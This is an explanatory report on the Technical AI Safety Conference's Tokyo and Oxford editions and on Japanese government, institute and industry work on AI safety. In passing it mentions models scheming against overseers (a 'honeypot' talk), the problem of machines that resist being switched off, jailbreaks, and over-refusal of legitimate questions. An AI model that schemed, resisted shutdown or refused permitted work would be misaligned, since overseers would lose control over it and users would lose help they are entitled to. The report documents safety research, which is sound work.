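# The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) and AI Safety Work in Japan

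## What is the Technical AI Safety Conference, and why is it no longer in Tokyo?

The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) is a small research meeting that is free to attend. It took place in Tokyo in April 2024 and April 2025, and in Oxford in May 2026. AI Safety Tokyo, a volunteer study group, and Noeon Research, an AI company, organised the two Tokyo editions. Noeon Research organised the Oxford edition with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, part of the University of Oxford.

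Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and on understanding and testing them. Law and policy are a separate field, though TAIS has included a good deal of both over time. Alignment is the part of technical AI safety that deals with a system's goals. Alignment researchers try to prevent programs from competently doing things their makers never wanted. TAIS is mostly field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and putting them in touch with each other, rather than doing the research itself. The Tokyo editions published no proceedings, and in 2025 the organisers picked papers themselves, without peer review.

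### Before TAIS

TAIS had a forerunner with different organisers, the Japan AI Alignment Conference. Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, and Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience, hosted it on 11 and 12 March 2023 at a conference centre in Kudanshita, central Tokyo. They wrote on the event's website that safety research in Japan and in the West had gone forward "mostly independently", and that they wanted to get the two sides talking. The first morning was introductory and included a conversation between Ryota Kanai, Araya's chief executive, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. Participants gave many of the second day's talks, on subjects including embodiment, machine consciousness and the governance of very capable AI.

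The hosts had aimed for 30 to 40 people and got 65, of whom 27 came from Japan, 21 came from the West and 17 joined online. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that nearly all the Japanese participants who answered a survey said they knew more about alignment than before. People who already knew the subject got much less out of the conference, and Conjecture thought it had probably not advanced their research ideas at all.

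Language was one obstacle. Everyone spoke English, but not with equal ease, and the word "alignment" is hard to translate into Japanese. Another was a difference in starting assumptions. Conjecture got the impression that many Japanese researchers expect a superintelligent machine to be conscious and to get on with people by default, which would leave little of an alignment problem to solve. One senior researcher from RIKEN, a large national research institute, told the meeting that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible but that "living alongside one seems possible". Conjecture traced this outlook to Buddhist and Shinto ideas, though one weekend with a few dozen people is weak evidence for that. The interest in machine consciousness was real, however, and it appears again at TAIS.

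After the event, a Slack channel for alignment in Japan grew to nearly 150 members, Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time, and a nonprofit called the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) was founded. Conjecture could not tell whether it had started a lasting conversation or a few short-lived chats, and was unsure whether it was the right organisation to try again.

By then Blaine William Rogers, a machine learning engineer who had worked for a self-driving car startup, had already begun a second effort. He founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023 and funded it himself. He later described its first year in a funding pitch for the group on Manifund, a website where donors back projects. He said he had believed when he started, based on "some light research", that he was the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety. His highest hope was for the group to become the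 AI safety hub for Asia.

Rogers ran a *benkyōkai*, or study group, which met every week to discuss a paper or a development in policy. It met 47 times in the first year, with between 4 and 13 people at each meeting and 7 on average. Fifty-two different people came, 31 of them more than once. They included staff from Google, Amazon and Rakuten and academics from the University of Tokyo and RIKEN. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, was a guest lecturer. Rogers gave these figures while asking for money, but they are so modest that he is unlikely to have inflated them. Most of the group's members were in mid-career, which Rogers thought might be unique among local safety groups, which tend to attract students.

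Noeon Research provided most of the money for a conference. The company was founded in 2020 and has about 30 staff, according to Japan Dev's recruitment profile, *Noeon Research*. Its product, which it hopes will have general abilities, turns a problem written in ordinary language into a formal structure that specialised solver software can work on, so that people can inspect and reverse each step. The company explains in TokyoDev's recruitment profile, also titled *Noeon Research*, that it focuses on interpretability "in order to unlock capabilities safely". The main sponsor of TAIS therefore develops general-purpose AI itself and has a commercial interest in one particular answer to the safety problem.

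The two organisations also share people. The member list on AI Safety Tokyo's self-introduction page (*自己紹介*) lists Rogers as Noeon's research communications officer and Kaitlan Melone, who co-hosted the 2025 conference, as its operations and talent acquisition liaison. It also includes Andrei Krutikov, Noeon's chief executive. Because of this overlap, the study group's and the company's reports that TAIS went well are not very independent of each other.

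### Tokyo, 2024

The case for Tokyo was that Japan had specialists whom researchers elsewhere were missing. *Announcing TAIS 2024* picked out four areas: singular learning theory (a branch of statistics), collective behaviour, artificial life, and consciousness. The organisers set themselves four goals:

- to show Japanese researchers new to the field how people do technical safety research in practice;
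- to let established safety researchers share ideas;
- to build a good international reputation for AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research;
- to establish a "Schelling conference" for technical safety, meaning one that people in the field would converge on without having to arrange it.

The organizers had the 2023 conference in mind when they planned for both experienced researchers and newcomers. After the event, they said they had met the first three goals and that the fourth remained to be seen. The third goal is odd because it concerns the hosts rather than the field, but they at least stated it openly.

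The announcement gave a single date, 5 April, and room for 150 people. The event grew to two days, 5 and 6 April, at the Plaza Heisei in Odaiba, on Tokyo Bay. It was a lecture series with 18 talks on six research agendas:

- Mechanistic interpretability takes a trained neural network apart to find out what its internal components compute.
- Developmental interpretability follows a network through its training and looks for the abrupt changes at which new abilities appear. Its mathematics is singular learning theory, the work of the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe.
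- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems too capable for people to check directly, for instance by having weaker AIs watch stronger ones, with a human at the top of the chain.
- Agent foundations is the theory of goal-directed systems, which its researchers hope will lead to designs they can prove safe. One of its standing problems is how to build a machine that will let people switch it off.
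- Causal incentives research draws a diagram of causes and effects around an AI agent, to work out which parts of its surroundings the agent has a reason to influence. A working group on the subject appears under Google DeepMind in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).
- Artificial life, or ALIFE, recreates features of living things in software, and its researchers study among other things how purposeful-looking behaviour can emerge from simple rules.

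The speakers included Hoagy Cunningham of Anthropic, Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and Scott Emmons of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Ryan Kidd came from MATS, which trains new safety researchers, and James Fox from the London Initiative for Safe AI. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden represented Timaeus, the main organisation behind developmental interpretability. This was an impressive line-up for a small group with a study circle of seven. The organisers named nine of the 19 speakers when they wrote the event up. Those nine were mostly from Western organisations, and only one, Manuel Baltieri of Araya, worked at a Japanese organisation, though the share may have been higher among all 19.

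The open call for research did less well than the invitations. It drew 25 submissions, of which the organisers judged 19 relevant. They offered talks to 5 and posters to the other 14, but only 7 people presented posters, 2 of them in absentia. Noeon Research had offered travel and accommodation to accepted presenters. Fazl Barez and Alex Spies shared the prize for best poster, Barez for work on how language models relearn removed concepts and Spies for work on neural networks that solve mazes.

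The organisers counted 105 people attending in person, including speakers. About 400 different viewers watched the live stream, but never more than 18 at once, so most online viewers stayed only briefly. The talks were in English, without simultaneous interpretation, which the organisers had found too expensive. The website, press releases and official messages had Japanese versions. According to AI Safety Tokyo's event notice, Reaktor Japan, a software consultancy, was a second sponsor, and Effective Altruism Japan helped with translation.

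### Tokyo, 2025

The organisers began work on the second edition in October 2024 with a call for papers of up to eight pages. They widened the scope to include AI governance, artificial consciousness and the ethical treatment of machines. They invited anything that would advance AI safety in Japan, including position papers on topics that Japanese researchers had neglected.

The event on Saturday 12 April 2025 was much smaller than the first conference. It ran from noon to five o'clock at Tokyo Midtown, an office and shopping complex, and consisted of an opening talk and two 105-minute workshops. Kanai, who had co-hosted the 2023 conference, led the first workshop, on global workspace theory as a key to consciousness in AI. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised parts at once. Adam Gleave, who heads the American safety research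 nonprofit FAR.AI, led the second, on the risks of advanced AI and how to secure it. A Japanese researcher therefore led half of the main programme, on the topic that had set Japanese participants apart two years before. The published agenda has no poster session, although according to the call for papers, most accepted papers were to become posters.

Attendance is harder to establish for 2025 than for 2024. The registration page, the Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025), offered 120 seats, with 80 places at an evening social, and now reads "169 Went". An earlier version of the page, from before the event, showed 203 "Going" and the event already full. Since the room had 120 seats, 169 cannot be the number of people who were in it, and the counter almost certainly tracks registrations. The registrations do show that more people wanted to come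 than the room could hold, which is only mildly encouraging for a free event on a Saturday.

### Oxford, 2026

The third edition took place on Thursday 14 May 2026 at the University of Oxford's Examination Schools. The conference's registration page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, lists the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research as partners and MATS as sponsor, and does not mention AI Safety Tokyo. The venue had a capacity of 300, including staff, speakers and poster presenters, which is nearly three times the number of people who attended in Odaiba.

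The full-day programme had eight talks and two panels. Barez of the University of Oxford, who won the poster prize in 2024, opened with a talk on what it means to understand. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind spoke about "honeypots", realistic test situations that give a model a chance to scheme against its overseers so that researchers can see whether it does. The organisers did not broadcast her talk. Gary Marcus of New York University, a long-standing critic of large language models, argued that these models are not the way to alignment. Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London covered methods for verifying that a machine learning system is robust, and Sara Bernardini of Oxford discussed the design of autonomous systems that take account of risk. Oliver Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation spoke about modelling the risk of losing control of AI.

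Policy was much more prominent than before. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI spoke about regulating the most advanced systems, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge spoke about the prospects for cooperation between the West and China. A panel from the Oxford institute discussed recent developments in the United States, China and the European Union. Japan was not named in the panel's title, although it had passed its own AI law the year before.

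Judging by its agenda, this was a British conference on AI safety and governance with a Tokyo sponsor, Noeon Research. None of the eight speakers came from a Japanese institution. The closest thing to a Japanese presence was on the other panel, about AI reasoning, where Noeon's Krutikov was a panellist and its Rogers was the moderator. None of the talk titles mentions artificial life, consciousness or singular learning theory, the specialities that had been the original argument for meeting in Tokyo.

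The organisers don't appear to have said publicly why TAIS left Japan. On the Oxford page, they welcome back everyone who came in 2024 and 2025 but don't mention the change of country. Several known circumstances may have contributed, though none of them explains the move and the reason may be something else entirely. Rogers moved back to the United Kingdom in late 2024, but he still co-hosted the Tokyo edition the following April. After that edition, AI Safety Tokyo was still looking for sponsors and collaborators for TAIS 2026, and Rogers wrote that another conference was "subject to collaboration and sponsorship". He added that the group lacked people with time for big projects more than it lacked money. Noeon Research has a British company, which handled the registration data for Oxford. Japan Dev lists Noeon's global headquarters as London, while TokyoDev lists it as Tokyo.

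As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have announced a 2027 conference in Tokyo or anywhere else. The call for papers for the 2025 conference was out by October 2024, but submissions for the 2024 conference stayed open until the end of January, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of an announcement.

AI Safety Tokyo continued after its founder left, but its meetings went from weekly to monthly. By the time of Rogers's 2025 update, 54 new people had attended. In October 2025 the group was still inviting people to monthly discussions in English on its web page *勉強会しませんか* (roughly, "won't you join our study group?"), and it referred those who preferred Japanese to ALIGN. Recent sessions had covered Japan's new AI law, ways to bypass language models' safeguards, and the idea that people might gradually lose their influence to AI without noticing. In November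 2025 the newest event listed on the group's page *Interested in AI Safety?* was still TAIS 2025, and in January 2026 its page on the Effective Altruism Forum listed no upcoming events. The group may well have kept meeting without advertising, since people join by email, but there is no public sign of a session in 2026.

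## What does the Japanese government do about AI safety?

The Japanese government began working on AI safety in the first half of 2023, at almost the same time as the Tokyo volunteers. For three years it relied on voluntary codes and guides, and its 2025 AI law has no penalties. In the second half of 2026 it began to draft binding duties for providers of the most capable systems, though these are not yet law.

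### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders agreed to hold talks on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The talks became known as the Hiroshima AI Process and moved quickly for diplomacy.

In October 2023 the G7 published 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and a code of conduct that covers them in more detail. Under these, developers should test their systems for dangers before and after release, watch for misuse, guard against theft and publish what the systems can and can't do. The dangers in the code include help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models, which comes close to the loss of control that worries many alignment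 researchers. Other points have less to do with safety in that sense, such as labelling AI-generated content, protecting personal data and working on problems like climate change.

In December 2023 the G7 combined these documents in a "comprehensive policy framework". It added joint projects, a version of the principles for everyone who handles AI, and a report on generative AI by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does research and sets standards for its members. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group, with 49 countries and regions, so that countries outside the G7 could support the process. Members take on no legal duties, so the size of the group is better evidence of goodwill towards Japan than evidence that members have changed their rules.

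What was still missing was a way for outsiders to see whether companies follow the code. The OECD opened a reporting framework for this in early 2025. A company that takes part answers a questionnaire with seven sections:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages those risks and keeps its systems secure;
- what it publishes about its advanced systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
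- how it helps people recognise AI-generated content;
- what research and investment it puts into safety;
- what it does to advance wider human interests.

The OECD then publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and large Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu. The total has probably risen since.

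No company has to adopt the code or file a report, and the OECD does not audit answers to the questionnaire. Companies that report do describe their practices under the same headings, which makes those practices easier to compare, and a company that publishes a false answer risks embarrassment. But a company's description of its own precautions is weak evidence that its systems are safe.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

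The government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, two months before the first TAIS. In a July 2026 slide presentation, the institute describes its founding as a follow-up to the Hiroshima AI Process (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its three roles are to support the government with research on evaluation and standards, act as a hub for AI safety in Japan, and work with similar institutes abroad, but it isn't a regulator.

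J-AISI's secretariat is part of the IPA, a public body that answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency, so J-AISI is not really a separate agency either. The IPA was called the Information-technology Promotion Agency until recently and is now the Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in J-AISI, including the Ministry of Defense and the National Police Agency. So do the IPA and four public research institutes: RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. A council under the Cabinet Office reviews policy, and a steering committee under J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, assesses projects. Murakami came from IBM Japan and the insurance industry, and is still group chief data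 officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

J-AISI defines AI safety much more broadly than the researchers at TAIS do. The definition, in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), describes a state with four parts, all resting on a "human-centric approach":

- Safety and fairness reduce the physical, psychological and economic risks of using AI.
- Privacy prevents the improper use of personal data.
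- Security deals with weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside.
- Transparency lets people verify a system and gives them suitable information about it.

A hiring program that discriminates and a chatbot that leaks customer records are therefore both safety failures. A system that pursues goals its makers never intended would presumably count too if it did harm, but the definition doesn't mention that problem specifically, and the report has no heading for alignment. A broad definition makes sense for an institute that serves twelve ministries, but it also means that Japan can increase its "AI safety" spending without funding any more alignment work.

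The institute's main products are two guides for companies. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* covers what to check in an AI system, and a revision in March 2025 extended it to systems that handle images and other media as well as text. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* explains how a company can attack its own system to find its faults. J-AISI published it in 2024, then tested the method on a prototype and added the detailed procedures and reports to the guide in March 2025.

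Companies found it hard to turn the guides' general advice into specific test questions and datasets, which took expertise and a lot of trial and error. So in September 2025 J-AISI released a free evaluation tool, with its source code and test data, for companies to use or adapt. About ten companies joined a task force the following month to give feedback, and a public meeting about the tool in February 2026 drew around 100 people. J-AISI gives no figure for how many companies use the tool. Still, it was sensible to test the guides in practice and then build the missing tool, which is probably more useful to an ordinary Japanese company than another set of principles.

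Much of J-AISI's other output is practical advice for business. It includes a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, a framework for responding to incidents, a guide to data quality and a handbook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. J-AISI also helps update the government's voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, takes part in international standards committees and runs working groups with companies.

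Abroad, J-AISI works mainly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes that the United States initiated and the United Kingdom now coordinates. The network first met in November 2024. Its members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. They run joint testing exercises, in which institutes try out evaluation methods together and compare what they learn. The second exercise covered how to evaluate language models across many languages, which matters to Japan because its citizens mostly don't use AI in English. The network released the reports on the second and third exercises at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

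At a meeting in San Diego that December, the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit in India, they published a document on what they agree about in AI evaluation and what remains open. One point of agreement was that an evaluation should have a clear purpose, which is modest progress for ten members over fifteen months. The network's joint exercises are probably more valuable, because the institutes can learn from each other's tests without agreeing on policy.

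J-AISI also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, whose purpose it describes only as cooperation for "a trusted AI ecosystem". The status report, five months later, mentions no test of an Anthropic model under the agreement. In it, J-AISI notes that the British and American institutes work with companies to evaluate models, and that Japan "also needs to explore cooperation" of this kind. It plans to start building an environment for third-party evaluation and to use it to assess how people could abuse the most advanced models. As of March 2026, the institute could help companies test their own products but was only beginning to prepare for independent tests of the most powerful systems.

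One reason is that J-AISI is small. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. By its own figures, the British institute had about 200, and the American institute and the European Union's AI Office had about 60 each. The institutes do different jobs, so their headcounts are only roughly comparable, but differences in counting can't explain a sevenfold gap with the United Kingdom.

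J-AISI acknowledges other difficulties. AI specialists are scarce in Japan and elsewhere, and limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make them harder to hire. The institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules and systems for handling information. It writes that its layers of governance make it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly". More money would help with hiring but would do little to ease coordination among twelve ministries.

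### The AI Promotion Act and the Basic Plan

The AI Promotion Act gave this work a basis in law. According to the Cabinet Office, the act was promulgated on 4 June 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. The office says Japan passed the law because it was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the risks. The law created a headquarters for AI strategy, which the prime minister convenes, and requires the government to draw up a Basic Plan for AI.

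The act is mostly about promoting AI. Its main provision on harm is Article 16, under which the government can investigate problems such as deepfakes and copyright infringement, with technical support from J-AISI. After investigating, the government can only give guidance and advice, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article on the little-known Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

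The Cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on AI on 23 December 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) quotes its aim to "create reliable AI" and its warning that Japan lags further each year behind other advanced nations and some smaller economies. The government's outline of the plan, *人工知能基本計画（概要）*, lists four pillars: using AI, developing it, governing it, and adapting industry and society to it. The governance pillar covers cooperation with other countries, guidelines, investigations, and a stronger J-AISI as the base for evaluation. The plan also called for immediately increasing J-AISI's staff to about double its size, and for technical evaluation of AI models.

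The government began revising the plan within six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a June 2026 report that draws on Jiji Press, attributes the early revision to rapid advances in AI. In the draft, the government highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and promised to cooperate more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers against misuse.

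The strategy headquarters settled the draft revision on 10 July 2026 and the Cabinet approved it four days later, as MLex reported in *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). Like the first plan, the second is largely an economic programme. It aims to speed up the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and to keep Japan from depending on any one supplier or country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi went further on safety in her remarks on 10 July, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). She said the government would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen J-AISI so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI for itself.

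It is less clear whether J-AISI's staff has doubled, because the institute does not appear to have published a headcount since March. The March report lists six teams in the secretariat, while the July slides show three, one of them for evaluation and research. That could be a reorganisation around testing or just a simpler diagram. On 22 October Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara was still asking a minister to strengthen J-AISI further, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026).

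The review of the law has moved faster. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of new rules, which 日本時事新聞 described the next day. Companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the state. The government could issue recommendations, then orders backed by penalties.

The working group had a fuller outline a week later, on 18 November. The duties would fall on providers of high-performance AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also apply to foreign companies, which matters because the leading models come from abroad. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), penalties would apply only to a company that defied a reporting duty or an order, not to one whose safety measures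 turned out to be poor.

This is still a big step for a government that had relied on advice. A duty to report would give officials information that they can now only request, and an order backed by a penalty is harder to ignore than a guide. But someone would have to judge whether a company's measures were adequate. J-AISI is the obvious candidate, and the small size of its staff would then matter much more. The rules could also change or stall before they reach parliament. Kihara said in October that the government would work out its measures on AI governance after the new year.

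### The Paris declaration and a Japanese summit

While the working group was drafting these rules, Takaichi took part online in an international meeting on AI safety and security that France held on 9 November 2026. Jiji Press reported that she named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges and called for international cooperation (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). Loss of control is much closer to alignment researchers' concerns than anything in J-AISI's definition of safety.

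The meeting produced a declaration in which governments and companies made three main commitments: to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, to hold everyone involved in AI responsible according to their role, and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories recognised that the network of institutes could help make test results comparable, and listed the Hiroshima process among the efforts they were building on. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained about its lack of enforcement power.

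Accounts differ on whether Japan signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, without Japan. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. On 11 November, Ziegler (2026) wrote in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, on a German-language news site about Japan, that Takaichi had not signed.

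Japan probably did sign, a little after the first group. The Canadian government noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the text was being updated. The Dutch text appears to be the later version, because it includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, as does the French presidency's own text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Canadian text does not. Ziegler may have relied on the earlier list. The Canadian list includes Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, but the Dutch one doesn't, so either at least one list is incomplete or a company changed its mind. A foreign ministry is still a better source than a news site on which governments signed.

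Takaichi also repeated at the Paris meeting that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. She had asked a minister in July to start arranging one with other countries, but she gave no date either time.

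## Who else works on AI safety in Japan?

Outside government policy, public research institutes and companies do most of the AI safety work in Japan, mainly on faults in AI products that people already use. A smaller group of academics and volunteers works on the dangers of much more capable systems, and some people do both kinds of work.

### The public research institutes

J-AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists 20 projects by its five partners, the IPA and four research institutes.

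At the National Institute of Informatics (NII), which develops open Japanese language models, safety mostly means that a chatbot doesn't give harmful answers. NII's main dataset, AnswerCarefully, has 1,800 risky questions with suitable answers, all written by people. Developers can train a model on 1,464 of the pairs and test it on the other 336. The questions cover 56 kinds of harm, some particular to Japan, such as discrimination by birthplace and phone scams in which the caller poses as a relative.

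In a 2025 presentation, *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い*, Satoshi Sekine of NII showed that an early NII model gave a list when asked for a cruel way to kill someone, but refused after training that included 244 safety examples. He also reported that human graders rated a much larger NII model, after safety training, far above GPT-3.5 and an Anthropic model on safety and usefulness. The test questions appear to come from the same family of data as the training examples, which would have favoured NII's model.

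A model can also score well by refusing too much, so in February 2026 NII released 85 borderline questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer (Hisami Suzuki, *LLM勉強会 安全性WGの取り組み*, 2026). Suzuki's group was also preparing data on weapons of mass destruction and on jailbreaks, attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

NII and J-AISI want to automate some of this testing. They plan to have one language model attack another over several turns of conversation, using tricks learned from human red teamers. By June 2025 they had surveyed existing methods but had no results to report.

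Researchers at NII also look for the causes of bad behaviour in models. *LLMの学習メカニズムの解明* (Isonuma, 2025) describes making a model forget part of its training data and comparing its output before and after. If a harmful answer disappears, the forgotten data probably contributed to it. Researchers can't simply search for the data responsible, because a model such as Meta's Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text.

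RIKEN's projects are mostly about reliability and fairness. Its researchers develop learning methods with mathematical guarantees and ways to clean up inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a neural network. They also built a program that teaches people to make less biased decisions. Several participants in a trial doubted that the program was fair, but it prompted participants to re-examine their own criteria. A separate RIKEN team under Hitomi Yanaka studies how AI systems represent meaning and draw inferences, and aims to build systems that can explain themselves (Yanaka, 2026, *Explainable AI Team*).

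The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) came to AI safety from industrial quality control. In 2018 it set up a committee with more than ten companies, which has met almost weekly since. In 2020 the committee produced guidelines on the quality of machine learning, and in 2025 AIST added a set for generative AI.

Yutaka Oiwa, who is in charge of AIST's partnership with J-AISI, presented an agenda of 15 research problems for the next five to ten years in *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026). They include how to detect and suppress behaviour outside a system's intended scope, and how an AI can recognise that it should defer a judgement. The agenda is only a plan, but it is closer to the concerns of alignment researchers than most of the partners' projects are. AIST also evaluates the safety of methods for aligning language models with rules.

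The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) works on false information and is building a tool that breaks a language model's answer into questions and checks each against the web. In one demonstration, a model wrote the plot of an imaginary film about Norinaga Motoori, an Edo-period scholar, and the tool looked for historical errors. NICT's other work on the partners' list includes supplying Japanese web text to AI developers. Its largest dataset, at 22.9 terabytes, still contained discriminatory language, so this work contributes more to Japanese AI development than to safety.

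### The "All Japan/One Team" benchmarks

In October 2025 Sekine and J-AISI launched "All Japan/One Team", a volunteer project to build safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) for generative AI in Japan. The idea came out of an NII symposium that summer. About 60 people joined the first meeting, and by May 2026 the project had 122 active members and a new name, JAI-Trust.

In *JAI-Trust 日本の生成AIの安全性とセキュリティーのベンチマーク構築プロジェクト* (2026), Sekine explains why the project works as a community. A company can't easily grade its own model honestly, and no single organisation can impose its definition of safety on everyone else. Developers still need something more concrete than a guideline, so the project's members propose tests and let the public judge them.

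The original plan had eight categories: safety, specialist fields, jailbreaks, security, AI agents, multimodal AI (which handles images or sound as well as text), robotics, and a platform for running the tests. "Safety" was itself divided into bias, harmful conversations, leaks of information, misuse and false information. Sekine leads the project, with deputies from NII and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model company, and J-AISI's director Murakami as adviser. By May 2026 there were ten subgroups:

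| Subgroup | Leader's organisation |
|---|---|
| Bias | Megagon Labs, part of Recruit |
| Risks from conversation with AI | NTT |
| False information | Mitsubishi Electric |
| Specialist fields (agriculture) | National Agriculture and Food Research Organization |
| Jailbreaks | EY ShinNihon, an audit firm |
| Information leaks | SB Intuitions |
| Security and AI agents | Institute of Information Security; SherLOCK |
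| Multimodal AI | AIST |
| Robotics | AIST |
| Evaluation platform | Kagoshima University |

Misuse had no subgroup of its own on the May list, although some of it would fall under jailbreaks and security.

NTT's subgroup studies attachment, dependence, manipulation and encouragement of suicide. Tests for these risks are hard to write because whether a reply does harm depends on who receives it. For example, a remark about Santa Claus that is harmless to an adult may be wrong to tell a child. Hiroaki Sugiyama of NTT (2026) explained that the subgroup chose to begin with children. Sugiyama knew of child-safety benchmarks abroad but none in Japan.

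The project will publish its training data but keep the test questions secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass the test. The platform subgroup also wants to withhold the marks for individual answers, according to its presentation *評価プラットフォーム* (2026). This protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the marking is fair. NII paid for the first year, and J-AISI was to pay from April 2026. The main construction work runs until March 2027, and when the project began, its organisers had not decided what would follow.

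### Companies

J-AISI also runs a Business Demonstration Working Group, set up in March 2025. More than 30 organisations take part, in four subgroups: robotics, healthcare, data quality, and conformity assessment (checking products against a standard). The subgroups choose practical cases and try out ways of evaluating them, according to J-AISI's status report. AIST leads the robotics subgroup, whose members include Hitachi, Fujitsu, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Panasonic (Yoshihiro Nakabo, 2026, *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*).

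The task force that tried out J-AISI's evaluation tool includes the Japanese model developers NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions, as well as Microsoft and Citadel AI, a testing company. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) records their complaints that companies lacked a common idea of AI safety and a clear pass mark, and found it hard to show that spending on safety pays off. They worried about AI that is "safe but inconvenient" as well as AI that is unsafe. The task force also interviewed experts, most with a background in law or governance, who wanted test results to count as evidence that a company had taken reasonable care.

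For these companies, safety is therefore partly a matter of reputation and legal liability, which gives them a practical reason to test their products. The guide the tool is based on has ten headings, including toxic output, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. Like J-AISI's definition of safety, it does not specifically mention unintended goals.

The company Citadel AI sells software for testing and monitoring AI, and NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, commissioned it to research how to strengthen AI safety, according to Citadel AI's presentation to the October 2025 symposium.

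By December 2025, 24 organisations in eight countries had published reports under the Hiroshima process, and Japan had more participating companies than any other country, according to a University of Tokyo report on a workshop about the process. Arisa Ema's laboratory at the university wrote a handbook to help companies prepare their reports.

The AI Governance Association is an industry body in Tokyo. In June 2026, it set up a research group with the Trust & Safety Association on the safety of AI-generated content, according to a press release on PR Times (2026). The group planned to cover technology, law and ethics, and to publish a report.

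### Universities and the 2025 JSAI conference

On 29 May 2025, the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) had an afternoon of talks on safety measures for large models. The nine organisers included Murakami, Sekine and researchers from NICT, the University of Tokyo and universities abroad, according to JSAI (2025). J-AISI reported on the international network's joint tests. In *Towards a Safe Large-Scale Multilingual and Multicultural Language Model* (2025), Ema drew lessons from an international red-teaming challenge and argued that people from many fields must keep working out what counts as harmful in each region and culture.

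A 100-minute session on interpreting the inner workings of models followed that evening, with five talks. Two had co-authors from ALIGN, the alignment nonprofit, including Ryota Kanai, who had led a workshop at TAIS the month before. Alignment researchers in Japan thus have a small place at the country's main AI conference.

Some universities use the word "alignment" loosely. Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門 [Society and AI Research Division]* describes its work as alignment and safety research, but its listed aims concern rules and methods for using AI in society.

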